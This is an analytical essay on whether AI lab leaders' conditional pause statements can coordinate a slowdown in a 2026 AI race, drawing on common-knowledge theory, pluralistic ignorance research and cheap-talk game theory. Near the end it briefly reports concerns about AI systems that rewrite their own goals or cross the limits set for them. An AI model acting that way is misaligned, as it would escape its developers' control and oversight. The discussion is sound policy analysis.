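When Edward and Sally witnessed an event together, participants were on average 88% confident that Edward believed it had happened. Their confidence was 76% that he held a belief with two layers ("Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash"), 74% for four layers and 73% for six. The researchers then asked whether Edward would be justified in believing a sentence with eighteen layers, which nobody could follow. After a public event 63% said yes, compared with 23% when only one of the pair knew that the other knew. In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who see someone spill coffee. The figures were 90% when the guards could see each other and 18% when they couldn't.

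Participants also made a mistake when the guards couldn't see each other. They rated the layered beliefs about one-third likely, although nothing in the cartoon supported them. An executive who has learned in confidence that a rival wants to slow down could easily make the same mistake and assume the rival knows he has found out.

The samples in the 2026 studies are small, and no participant had to act on a belief. The coordination experiments bear more directly on the case for public statements, but in the 2014 study the experimenters broadcast the payoffs, and participants had no reason to doubt them. In the AI race, each side is unsure what its rival wants, and the rival is the one making the announcement.

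Those experiments also covered only cooperation in which both sides gain at once, which De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues (2019) call mutualistic cooperation in *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*. If it became common knowledge that one laboratory was in a prisoner's dilemma, its rivals would be sure that it meant to race.

### Common knowledge of words and of wishes

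A public statement makes it common knowledge, or something close to it, that the speaker said certain words. The case for conditional pause statements also requires the speaker's preference to become common knowledge. Everyone can know that Hassabis answered "I think so" at Davos, and conclude that everyone knows it. But under Lewis's conditions, they must also be able to conclude from his answer that he would stop, and that inference is open to dispute.

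Lewis later called his term "common knowledge" "unfortunate", because what it describes need not be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* adds that the cook at the barbecue creates common knowledge only if he is telling the truth. Otherwise he creates a shared false belief.

So if B thinks an unwilling laboratory would have made the same statement, B's estimate stays at 80%, however many people heard it. Doubts can become common knowledge too. David Sacks publicly dared the companies to act on their own, and ControlAI publicly warned its followers against "deliberately vague statements". Each laboratory now has reason to think that the others have heard the sceptical reading as well as the hopeful one.

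How much a statement achieves therefore depends on how the speaker delivers it and who is listening. A private assurance between two chief executives can be franker than a public statement, and it can make the words common knowledge between the two of them. But that common knowledge doesn't extend to anyone else. Even if every pair of chief executives exchanged such assurances, the words might not become common knowledge among the whole group.

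The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Chwe's model of this with people deciding whether to join a revolt. The same model applies to four laboratories, each willing to stop if at least three of the four do. Suppose they talk only in pairs. A and C each talk to B and D, but A and C don't talk to each other, and neither do B and D. A knows that B and D are willing but knows nothing about C. If C were unwilling, B would need both A and D to stop, and B doesn't know whether D is willing. So A can't count on B, and for the same reason can't count on D. The other laboratories are in the same position, so all four race. Now suppose that A, B and C all talk to one another, and D talks only to C. There are still four pairs talking, but A, B and C each know that the other two are willing and that all three know it, so they can stop.

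Hassabis spoke to Bloomberg in January, and marchers outside Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI cited his remarks in March. The march may have done more than the broadcast to make his remarks common knowledge among the labs, because each company could assume that the other two had heard about the same demand.

His wording was a weakness, however. Asked what he would advocate, he replied, "I think so". Pinker (2025) argues in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* that polite euphemisms, unlike blunt statements, don't create common knowledge, because they leave each side unsure what the other took them to mean. "I think so" is closer to a euphemism. The marchers heard the answer they had wanted, while Robert Wright called it "a pretty easy thing to say".

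Who is present also matters. *Faulty Communication*, a study of variations on Rubinstein's game, finds that coordination can still fail when several players meet publicly but never all together. Hassabis and Amodei shared a panel at Davos, but a conference with only two or three of the rivals leaves each of them unsure how the absent ones interpreted it.

A joint statement avoids most of these problems. Everyone who signs has seen the same text and knows that the others have seen it, and the signers must work out where they differ in order to agree on the wording. A mediator could also help. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that a mediator who informs both players in the same way can make coordination possible, as long as messages rarely fail.

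The closest thing to a joint statement so far is the set of public replies to Amodei's September essay. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all replied on the day it appeared, so each can be nearly certain that the others know what Amodei proposed and know that all three broadly agreed. Their agreement covered pacing but not a pause.

Common knowledge is harder to create across borders. Chwe notes that censors typically crack down hardest on public communication, because people can act together on what they learn in public. Suppose that a censor keeps an American statement out of the press but that officials and executives read the original. Each of them would know about the statement without knowing who else did, like the neighbours De Freitas and colleagues describe, who each watch a vandal through a gap in the curtains.

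Chwe points out that even without a censor, common knowledge depends on shared symbols, because each person must know how the others will understand the message. An American reader might take a pause "in a verifiable manner" to mean that everyone submits to the same checks, while a Chinese reader might take it to mean foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres.

The American laboratory also has to guess how its Chinese rival understood its statement. Suppose it is 95% sure that the rival would be willing to stop, but only 85% sure that the rival received the statement and understood it correctly. The combined chance is about 81%, which is too low for the laboratory to stop, so it races even if the rival has in fact read and believed the statement.

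## Whether laboratories and governments misjudge each other's wish to slow down

The second step in the case for conditional pause statements is that each leader underestimates how much the others want restraint. If a leader has overestimated it, honest statements will make him less hopeful.

### When most people hold a view and think the others reject it

Psychologists call the supposed error pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group hold a view and wrongly believe that most others do not. Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport named it in 1931. In the usual example, a lecturer asks for questions after a lecture that nobody has followed, and no one raises a hand. Each student keeps quiet to avoid looking foolish, but takes everyone else's silence to mean that they understood.

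Laboratories could make the same mistake. Each company's leaders might believe that competition drives their own speed while ambition drives their rival's. But companies also race for other reasons, and the effect of a truthful statement depends on which reasons apply.

| Situation | What the laboratories want | What they believe about one another | What truthful statements do |
|---|---|---|---|
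| Pluralistic ignorance | Most want joint restraint | Most rivals want to race (wrong) | Correct the belief |
| Disagreement | Some want joint restraint, others do not | Roughly the truth | Confirm the split |
| Preference falsification | Something other than what they say in public | Right or wrong, depending on who sees through it | End the pretence |
| Correct belief that rivals will race | Most want joint restraint | Rivals want it too but will race anyway (right) | Very little |

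The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), uses "preference falsification" to mean misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. The term concerns what people say, whereas pluralistic ignorance concerns what they believe about one another. Preference falsification often produces pluralistic ignorance, but either can occur alone. The silent students misjudged one another without anyone lying. An executive who hides his wish to slow down from investors creates no pluralistic ignorance among his rivals if they know he is pretending.

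In the table's last row, every company reads its rivals' wishes correctly and still expects them to race. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, thinks that something like this holds at Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he writes that they see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. (In a strict prisoner's dilemma the assurance would not help, so he may be describing an assurance game.)

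### Three studies that measured both sides

To find pluralistic ignorance, researchers need to know what people think and what they believe others think. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller measured both for a 1993 paper on drinking at Princeton. They asked 132 undergraduates to rate, on an 11-point scale, how comfortable they and the average student were with students' drinking habits. The mean rating was about 5.3 for themselves and about 7 for the average student. If the sample was typical, the students either understated their own comfort or overestimated that of their peers.

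Prentice and Miller also followed a group of second-year students through the autumn term. The men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they had imagined, while the women's did not. So a mistaken belief about a group can become truer as people adjust to it. An AI researcher who wrongly thinks his colleagues are all happy with the pace might be happy with it himself after a year or two.

Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested what happens when people learn what others think. They brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, many of whom knew one another. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, the men guessed that about 63% of the others in their group agreed, and roughly three-quarters guessed too low.

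The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Each man next chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Of the men who were told the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 6% and 1% of the other men's wives. The difference in how many wives had such jobs was small enough to be due to chance.

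The largest study, by Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk (2024), used surveys of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries to measure willingness to act on climate change. On average, 69% of respondents said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but respondents thought that only 43% of their compatriots would. They underestimated their compatriots' willingness in every country.

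Respondents could say yes to that question without paying anything. Some may have overstated their own willingness while guessing realistically what others would pay, in which case part of the 26-point gap comes from inflated answers rather than mistaken beliefs. An executive who says he would stop if others did may likewise be overstating his willingness. The Saudi study is stronger on this point because the men gave up something to sign their wives up.

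The Riyadh case is still easier than the AI race. A man who signs up his wife faces less disapproval if 87% of his neighbours support him than if 63% do, so a higher estimate helps him even when some neighbours object. In the assurance game with payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, a laboratory needs to be 87.5% sure that its one rival will stop, so a correction as large as the one in Riyadh, from 63% to 87%, could leave both laboratories racing. With four rivals, each independently 87% likely to stop, the chance that all four do is 57%.

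### Whether executives and officials make this mistake

The people in these studies were students, husbands and members of the public. Chief executives of frontier laboratories are a much smaller group, and they have staff whose job is to understand competitors. There are so few of them that "most others" means little, and the question is whether Altman misjudges Amodei's wish to slow down, or Amodei misjudges Musk's.

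This error can occur even in small, well-informed groups. James Westphal and Michael Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors of medium-sized American companies and found that they tended to underestimate how much their fellow board members shared their concerns about the company's strategy, even though they met several times a year. Directors who thought they were alone were less likely to speak up, and their companies stuck with failing strategies for longer.

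Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley (2019) found a similar pattern on climate change among the American and Chinese publics and among samples of political and intellectual elites. Every group underestimated support for climate action. But people also tended to assume that others agreed with them, and this tendency would push anyone who wants to slow AI down toward overestimating how many others want the same. An executive who is frightened of his own product may wrongly suppose that his rivals are as frightened as he is.

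Information also leaks between AI companies in a way it doesn't between Riyadh households. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had worked at OpenAI before that. According to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" while "the same people express fear privately". If he is right, they misrepresent their views in public. But people who have worked at two rivals can tell one what they heard at the other, so the executives may mislead the public far more than they mislead each other.

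Coxon was also describing fear, and a frightened person may still want to go first. It is also unclear whether executives are under pressure to understate or overstate their wish to slow down. Martin points out that both companies are preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, which is a reason to understate it. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, sees the opposite incentive. He told Global Times (*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real*, 2026) that talk of a slowdown could let Anthropic present weaker revenue growth as responsible leadership.

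### The employees' letter

The best evidence about what people inside the laboratories want is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter that employees published on 28 July. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They added that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to pace automated AI development.

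The published count of names rose from 1,134 on the first day to the 1,324 recorded by the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, but OpenAI was more guarded, saying it believed that "at some point in the future" progress might be so fast that the world would need to pace it. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely", according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

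John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". His reason closely matches the argument for public statements, but it concerns only whether the world may need ways to slow down, not whether the signatories want to use them.

Many of the AI workers who signed the letter do not want a pause, at least for now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause". Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, was struck that staff of such bitter rivals had agreed at all. Both can be right, since the signatories wanted quite different things. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter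 Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, collects some of their comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who writes as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping".

The wording made that breadth possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants much stronger action, complained that the public would read "emerging risks" as today's security breaches while signatories could mean human extinction. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many people to sign. The ambiguity matters if the aim is to correct beliefs about what others want. A reader who sees Carroll and viemccoy under the same text may conclude that they want the same thing, and go from underestimating agreement to overestimating it.

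The number of signatures is weaker evidence of how common the view is than it seems. Andrew Trask, whose tally thezvi reproduced, divided each company's signatures as of the evening of publication by its headcount on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

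These counts include sales and office staff, and leave out people who agreed but did not sign because they never saw the letter or feared for their jobs. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. Still, the pattern gives little support to the hope that the letter would reveal a hidden majority. Nearly half the signatures came from the company that already had a reputation for caution, and thezvi noted that one major developer, xAI, was missing.

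The letter surprised observers. thezvi called it strong evidence that support was greater than "we thought", and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, became more optimistic about how the world would handle AI. This shows that outsiders had underestimated the employees' support. There is less evidence that the employees had underestimated one another's. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was glad that the view was "consensus across labs", but this does not quite show that he had thought otherwise.

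Employees of Google and OpenAI were more explicit in a separate letter on military uses of AI. They believed US officials were playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. They meant the letter to create a shared understanding. So some laboratory staff think that not knowing one another's views weakens them, although in this case each company only had to refuse a customer, not give up a lead.

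Critics of *Pacing the Frontier* disputed its premises, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky questioned the sincerity of the appeal, writing, "It is their company. They could just stop." Others suspected large companies of using safety to shut out smaller ones. Sinofsky's objection has some force against Amodei, who runs a company, but almost none against a researcher who doesn't.

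### Chief executives who agree and chief executives who don't

By mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all publicly favoured some form of pacing, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had indicated agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The speed of their replies to Amodei may suggest that each had been holding back a view he thought unpopular. Altman's reply lends this some support, since he wrote that the need for pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Rival companies had no direct way to follow that internal discussion.

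If Amodei underestimated his rivals' interest in restraint, he did so despite public evidence of it. Altman had told his employees the week before that OpenAI was considering a slower pace, and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the same letter as Amodei in July. Hassabis had been saying since January that he would favour a pause if everybody joined.

Two other chief executives disagreed openly. On the day Zhao signed the employees' letter, his boss Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", and told *The New York Times* that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". A few days earlier, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft had backed a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs the chips that most laboratories use, thinks the warnings of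 disaster are overblown.

"We would stop if they stopped" statements cannot resolve a difference of this kind, because Zuckerberg and Amodei understand each other well enough. Zhao's signature makes Meta's intentions less clear, but a rival predicting what the company will do has to give more weight to Zuckerberg, who controls it. His refusal leaves a well-funded developer outside any pause the others might agree to.

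### What surveys have and have not asked

In 2023, a team led by Katja Grace surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They were asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace than the current one, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one.

Many of the same researchers were worried. An online proposal titled *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* cites the survey's figures for substantial or extreme concern: 86% about AI-made disinformation, 79% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 73% about AI helping to make bioweapons. So researchers who fear AI's possible harms do not necessarily want it to arrive later. An executive's warnings may not mean he wants to slow down either, since that inference would often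 be wrong about researchers in general. The survey predates the systems that alarmed people in 2026, and opinions may have shifted since.

The American public is more united. In a 2023 poll by YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% of voters wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

None of these surveys measured pluralistic ignorance, because they asked people for their own views on slowing down but not how many of their colleagues, competitors or fellow citizens they thought would give the same answer. No survey appears to have asked AI laboratory staff, executives or officials both questions. The claim that each side underestimates the others' wish to slow down therefore rests on anecdote and on analogy with pluralistic ignorance about drinking, women's work and the climate.

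The online proposal would narrow the gap a little. It describes a survey of laboratory staff about a pledge to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier laboratory sign. A website would keep the names secret until enough people had signed, but publish a running total for each company under a code letter. Signatories would learn from the totals how many others were willing, as the informed group did in the Saudi study. The totals would also come closer than an open letter to measuring what people would do, since people who sign risk their jobs if the number is reached. The proposal also lists obstacles. Foreign researchers could lose their visas, employees of Chinese laboratories could face worse than dismissal, and there is no reliable way to check where signatories work without some risk of exposing them.

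### What Washington has said

President Trump rejected the September appeals within a day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, and he called the danger a hoax in a phone call to a conference where Huang was speaking. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising things that he said would not happen.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that he also told CNN that nobody needed to panic, and asked for a meeting with industry leaders to agree on safeguards.

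Johnson objected to a moratorium that China would ignore. If Beijing offered to stop too, and inspectors could check, his objection would be much weaker, so a credible Chinese statement might move him. No Chinese offer would change Trump's belief that the danger is a hoax, and someone who sees no danger has no reason to give anything up for a joint pause.

Other politicians disagreed with both of them. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted immediate action, and Democratic Representative Ro Khanna called for a full pause on self-improving AI. Republican Senator Ted Cruz discussed legislation on AI's catastrophic risks, and Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of Congress. Some Republicans hold views other than Trump's, but he is the person who would negotiate with China.

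### What Beijing has said

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered the American executives on 14 September, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of good global governance. Commentators in *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, described the appeals and Johnson's reply as two forms of the same effort to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down, saying, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

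Ma's description of a prisoner's dilemma is a belief about American preferences, and Amodei gave his Chinese readers grounds for it. In the essay where he asked the industry to slow down, Amodei also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and for democracies to keep "as large as possible" a lead. A Chinese official who concludes that Amodei wants China to stay behind has read him correctly. An official who also concludes that Amodei is only pretending to fear the technology is probably wrong, but nothing in the essay's demands would help the official see that.

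Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, told Qi that Americans wrongly assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive and author, said one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries is the idea that China would keep going if America slowed down.

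Chinese leaders share some of the worry. In June Premier Li Qiang warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. But he called for faster regulation and did not ask for slower development.

Senior Chinese experts addressed the question at a forum in Hong Kong in December, after Amodei and Altman had published further essays. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. The Free Press Journal, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reports that he opposed curbing progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked AI strategy institute, thought that evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil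 aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

Chinese speakers at public events stay close to official policy, so Kuran's warning applies to them at least as strongly as to American executives. Some may privately want a slowdown, but outsiders cannot count unstated preferences as evidence, and what Gao and Gong said gives Graylin's view little support. Their remarks don't refute him either, because nobody in Washington had offered to slow down if China did. Beijing was responding to American businessmen whose own president had overruled them.

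### The dialogue between the two governments

US and Chinese officials could use a planned dialogue on AI to correct their mistakes about each other in private. On 20 September, after talks in New York with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had agreed to set it up. He wanted a shared view of "common goals and common threats", and a way for the countries to notify each other of incidents that affect national security, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed the plan at their summit in Washington that week. Bessent had recently warned that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race, so he was not negotiating as a supporter of restraint.

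On 10 November he said that each side would have a direct channel for warning the other of serious incidents, and that they expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Headtopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) added that the dialogue would continue at a meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November.

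According to The Free Press Journal, Bessent and He do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen, and by December the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was uncertain. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong urged the two governments to make the channel work by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents a country must report.

Slowing down was never on the announced agenda. Each government might still learn something about the other's fears from a working incident channel, since a country that reports its accidents promptly gives some evidence that it takes them seriously. So far, the officials have agreed to talk about threats but have not publicly asked each other whether they would stop if the other side did, a question the chief executives keep answering.

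### Fear of China and the measured gap

Some of the American resistance may come from misjudging China's strength rather than its wishes. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, argues in the newsletter ChinaTalk that American anxiety no longer matches measurements of that strength. Several people in Washington told her that the United States should first get further ahead so that it could slow down safely. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

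Chinese models have always trailed on general measures of capability, she writes, but people point to China's other advantages whenever the gap looks comfortable. She thinks none of these would let China overtake during a short slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn the extra power into computing. It trains many AI researchers, but of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Its large stores of data help less than people suppose, because Chinese and American laboratories train their models on much the same internet, of which only about 1.1% is in Chinese.

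Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models differ. *Global Times* prefers a figure from Stanford University's AI Index, which puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. A small difference in scores is compatible with a lag of some months, because scores on an established test bunch together as models approach the top of it. Stopping for a year, rather than slowing for a few months, would also give China time to use its other advantages.

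If Qian is right, American officials overestimate how much a slowdown would hurt them. In the assurance game, this means they underestimate the payoff from stopping alone. Better data about Chinese capabilities could correct that error, but a statement by Hassabis or Amodei that he would stop if everyone did could not. Amodei's talk of "grave danger" from a Chinese lead probably makes officials more afraid of one.

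### When honesty brings bad news

In 2026, public statements revealed both agreement and disagreement, whereas their supporters tend to expect them to reveal more agreement than people had assumed. Suppose a laboratory initially thinks each of four rivals is 60% likely to be willing to stop. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four are willing is about 13%. Then all four make statements. Three turn out to be certainly willing, and the fourth is so hostile that the laboratory lowers its estimate for that rival to 10%. The chance that all four are willing falls to 10%, even though three of the four statements were good news.

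When everyone is already racing, a disappointment like this doesn't immediately change anyone's behaviour, but it is more dangerous when someone has begun to hold back. P. Wesley Schultz and colleagues (2007) told 290 Californian households how much electricity their neighbours used on average. Households that had used more than average cut down, but those that had used less increased their consumption unless the researchers added a smiling face to show approval. Altman and Amodei both say that their companies have slowed internal development, and Altman says this has hurt his company's competitive position. If they had hoped that others would follow, Zuckerberg, Trump and Gao have each given them a reason to speed up again.

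It is useful to know who is unwilling to slow down. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who signed the July letter, thinks a deal could begin with the United States and China alone because other countries would follow. If he is right, Americans who want a slowdown can concentrate on those two governments instead of reassuring one another.

The slowdown those governments turned down was also fairly broad. Trump and Guo were responding to a proposed slowdown of frontier AI in general, and Gao spoke against curbing AI progress as a whole. But Gao thought restrictions would be justified for systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's proposed speed limits are for AI that improves itself, which may partly overlap with those systems. At the forum, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, cautioned that the companies building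 such models may not know in advance when one will cross the limits set for it. An American statement limited to those systems, and without the demand for a larger lead, would propose something Beijing has not yet refused.

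## The objection that cheap talk reveals nothing

Honest statements would at least show rivals who is willing to stop. The cheap-talk objection is that rivals cannot tell which statements are honest.

### What a costless message can carry

Cheap talk is non-binding and doesn't directly change anyone's payoff, but listeners act on it, and a speaker who misleads a listener may suffer from what the listener then does. The name makes such messages sound worthless, a view that Farrell and Rabin (1996) call a verbal confusion in *Cheap Talk*.

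Their example is a job applicant, Sally, whose ability only she knows. A firm has a demanding job that suits someone of high ability and an easy job that suits someone of low ability. If Sally would be bored in the easy job if her ability is high, and miserable in the demanding job if it is low, she tells the firm the truth and the firm believes her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so the firm learns nothing from the claim. A message carries information only if some kinds of speaker are less likely to send it than others.

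In most cases, the speaker's and listener's interests partly align. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what a speaker can convey if he wants to exaggerate only up to a point. Suppose that each laboratory's willingness to stop lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that each wants its rivals to think it 0.1 more willing than it is. Rivals then couldn't trust exact figures. A laboratory at 0.5 would claim 0.6, rivals would learn to subtract 0.1, and it would claim 0.7 instead.

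Rough claims can still be informative, however. If laboratories say only "willing" or "unwilling", those above 0.3 will say "willing" and those below it "unwilling", and rivals will take the two words to mean about 0.65 and 0.15 on average. A laboratory at 0.2 would like rivals to think it is at 0.3. It says "unwilling" because 0.15 is much closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. No finer set of claims would be credible at this level of exaggeration, and if laboratories wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, rivals would learn nothing from even these two words.

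Anthropic's loose wording in June is not in itself a sign of bad faith, because people can sometimes believe a vague claim when they could not believe a precise one. But a rival who hears "willing" learns only that the speaker is above 0.3.

Talk can also fail because listeners ignore every statement. Speakers may then as well say anything, which gives listeners good reason to keep ignoring them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it is always possible. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd among people who share a language. Listeners normally start from what the words mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

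### Aumann's argument

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for statements about the speaker's plans. A statement is self-committing if a speaker who expects others to believe it has a reason to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. "I'm going to Eatery 2", said to a friend who wants to have dinner together, passes both tests.

In 1990 Aumann pointed out that "I will stop" is self-committing but does not reveal whether the speaker means to stop, even in the assurance game with payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0. It is self-committing because a laboratory whose rival believes it and stops gets 9 for stopping too and 8 for racing. But a laboratory that has already decided to race also wants to be believed, since it gets 8 if its rival stops and 7 if its rival races. A laboratory that means to stop wants to be believed even more, since it gets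 9 if its rival stops and 0 if its rival races. Both would therefore say "I will stop", and the listener learns only that the speaker wants it to stop, which was already clear from the payoffs. Aumann concluded that an agreement to stop "conveys no information about what the players will do".

In the prisoner's dilemma, the statement fails both tests. A laboratory that gets its rival to stop but keeps racing itself raises its payoff from 7 to 10, a gain of 3. In the assurance game, a laboratory that gets its rival to stop and then stops too raises its payoff from 7 to 9, a gain of 2. So a laboratory that would break its word gains more from making the statement than one that would keep it.

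A conditional pause statement is more a claim about payoffs than about plans, but the same problem arises, because a laboratory whose payoff from racing alone is 10 would like its rivals to think the payoff is 8.

Farrell answered Aumann's argument in 1988, when it was already circulating, by distinguishing speakers who choose their move first from those who choose their message first. The argument is compelling if the speaker has already decided to race. But if he speaks first and expects others to believe him, stopping becomes his best choice, so his statement helps make itself true. This gives some hope for the AI race, but laboratories plan training runs months ahead. A chief executive who calls for restraint after his company has scheduled its next model is closer to a speaker who chose his move first.

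### Why a laboratory bent on racing might say it

Aumann's insincere player wants to lull its rival into stopping. But few people expect Google DeepMind to halt its training runs because Anthropic has published an essay, and most critics of the AI companies suspect they have other motives for such statements.

Many who make this objection point to investors. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic published its June essay three days after confidentially filing for a share offering and about ten days after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. The Fudan analysis adds that the figures Anthropic used to show the danger, such as the share of its code that Claude writes, also advertise its technology. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that some observers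 wondered whether the company was stirring up hype. The shares rose about 7% on the morning Amodei published his November essay, eleven days after they began trading, though Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

Others suspect that the companies want regulation that hurts smaller competitors. According to Fudan University, Sacks accused Anthropic of using talk of risk to suppress cheaper open-source models, and Altman had earlier called its approach "fear-based marketing", though by September he was agreeing with Amodei about pacing. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the current market order or to slow its competitors while it recovered. The blogger at Tech Trenches argued that a company that has just raised $81 billion can more easily afford the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants Congress to require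 than one still trying to reach the frontier.

Recruitment is another possible motive. Hundreds of researchers signed the July letter, and a company that wants to hire or keep such people has something to gain from telling them it would stop under the right conditions.

The statement also gives a company a reason to carry on. In February Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures beforehand. Nolan reported that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop while competitors pressed ahead. "We would stop if they did" is a more attractive version of the same argument. On 9 June, five days after the essay, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the others had not stopped, the releases were strictly consistent with the statement, though Fudan University's analysts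 saw a contradiction. As long as rivals race, the statement is consistent with anything the speaker does.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think Anthropic's warning was a genuine call to slow down. He had read Amodei's essays and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

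These charges establish motives, but a sincere company would have most of the same ones. Timing is also weak evidence, since companies that release models and raise money this often will rarely publish anything in a quiet month. Tech Trenches admits that it cannot prove anyone timed the announcements. Anthropic's prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, which is unlikely to build hype. But rivals don't need to prove bad faith to discount the statement. If an insincere company would have half a dozen reasons to make it, rivals can learn little from it about whether the company is sincere.

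### Why the conditions make it cheaper

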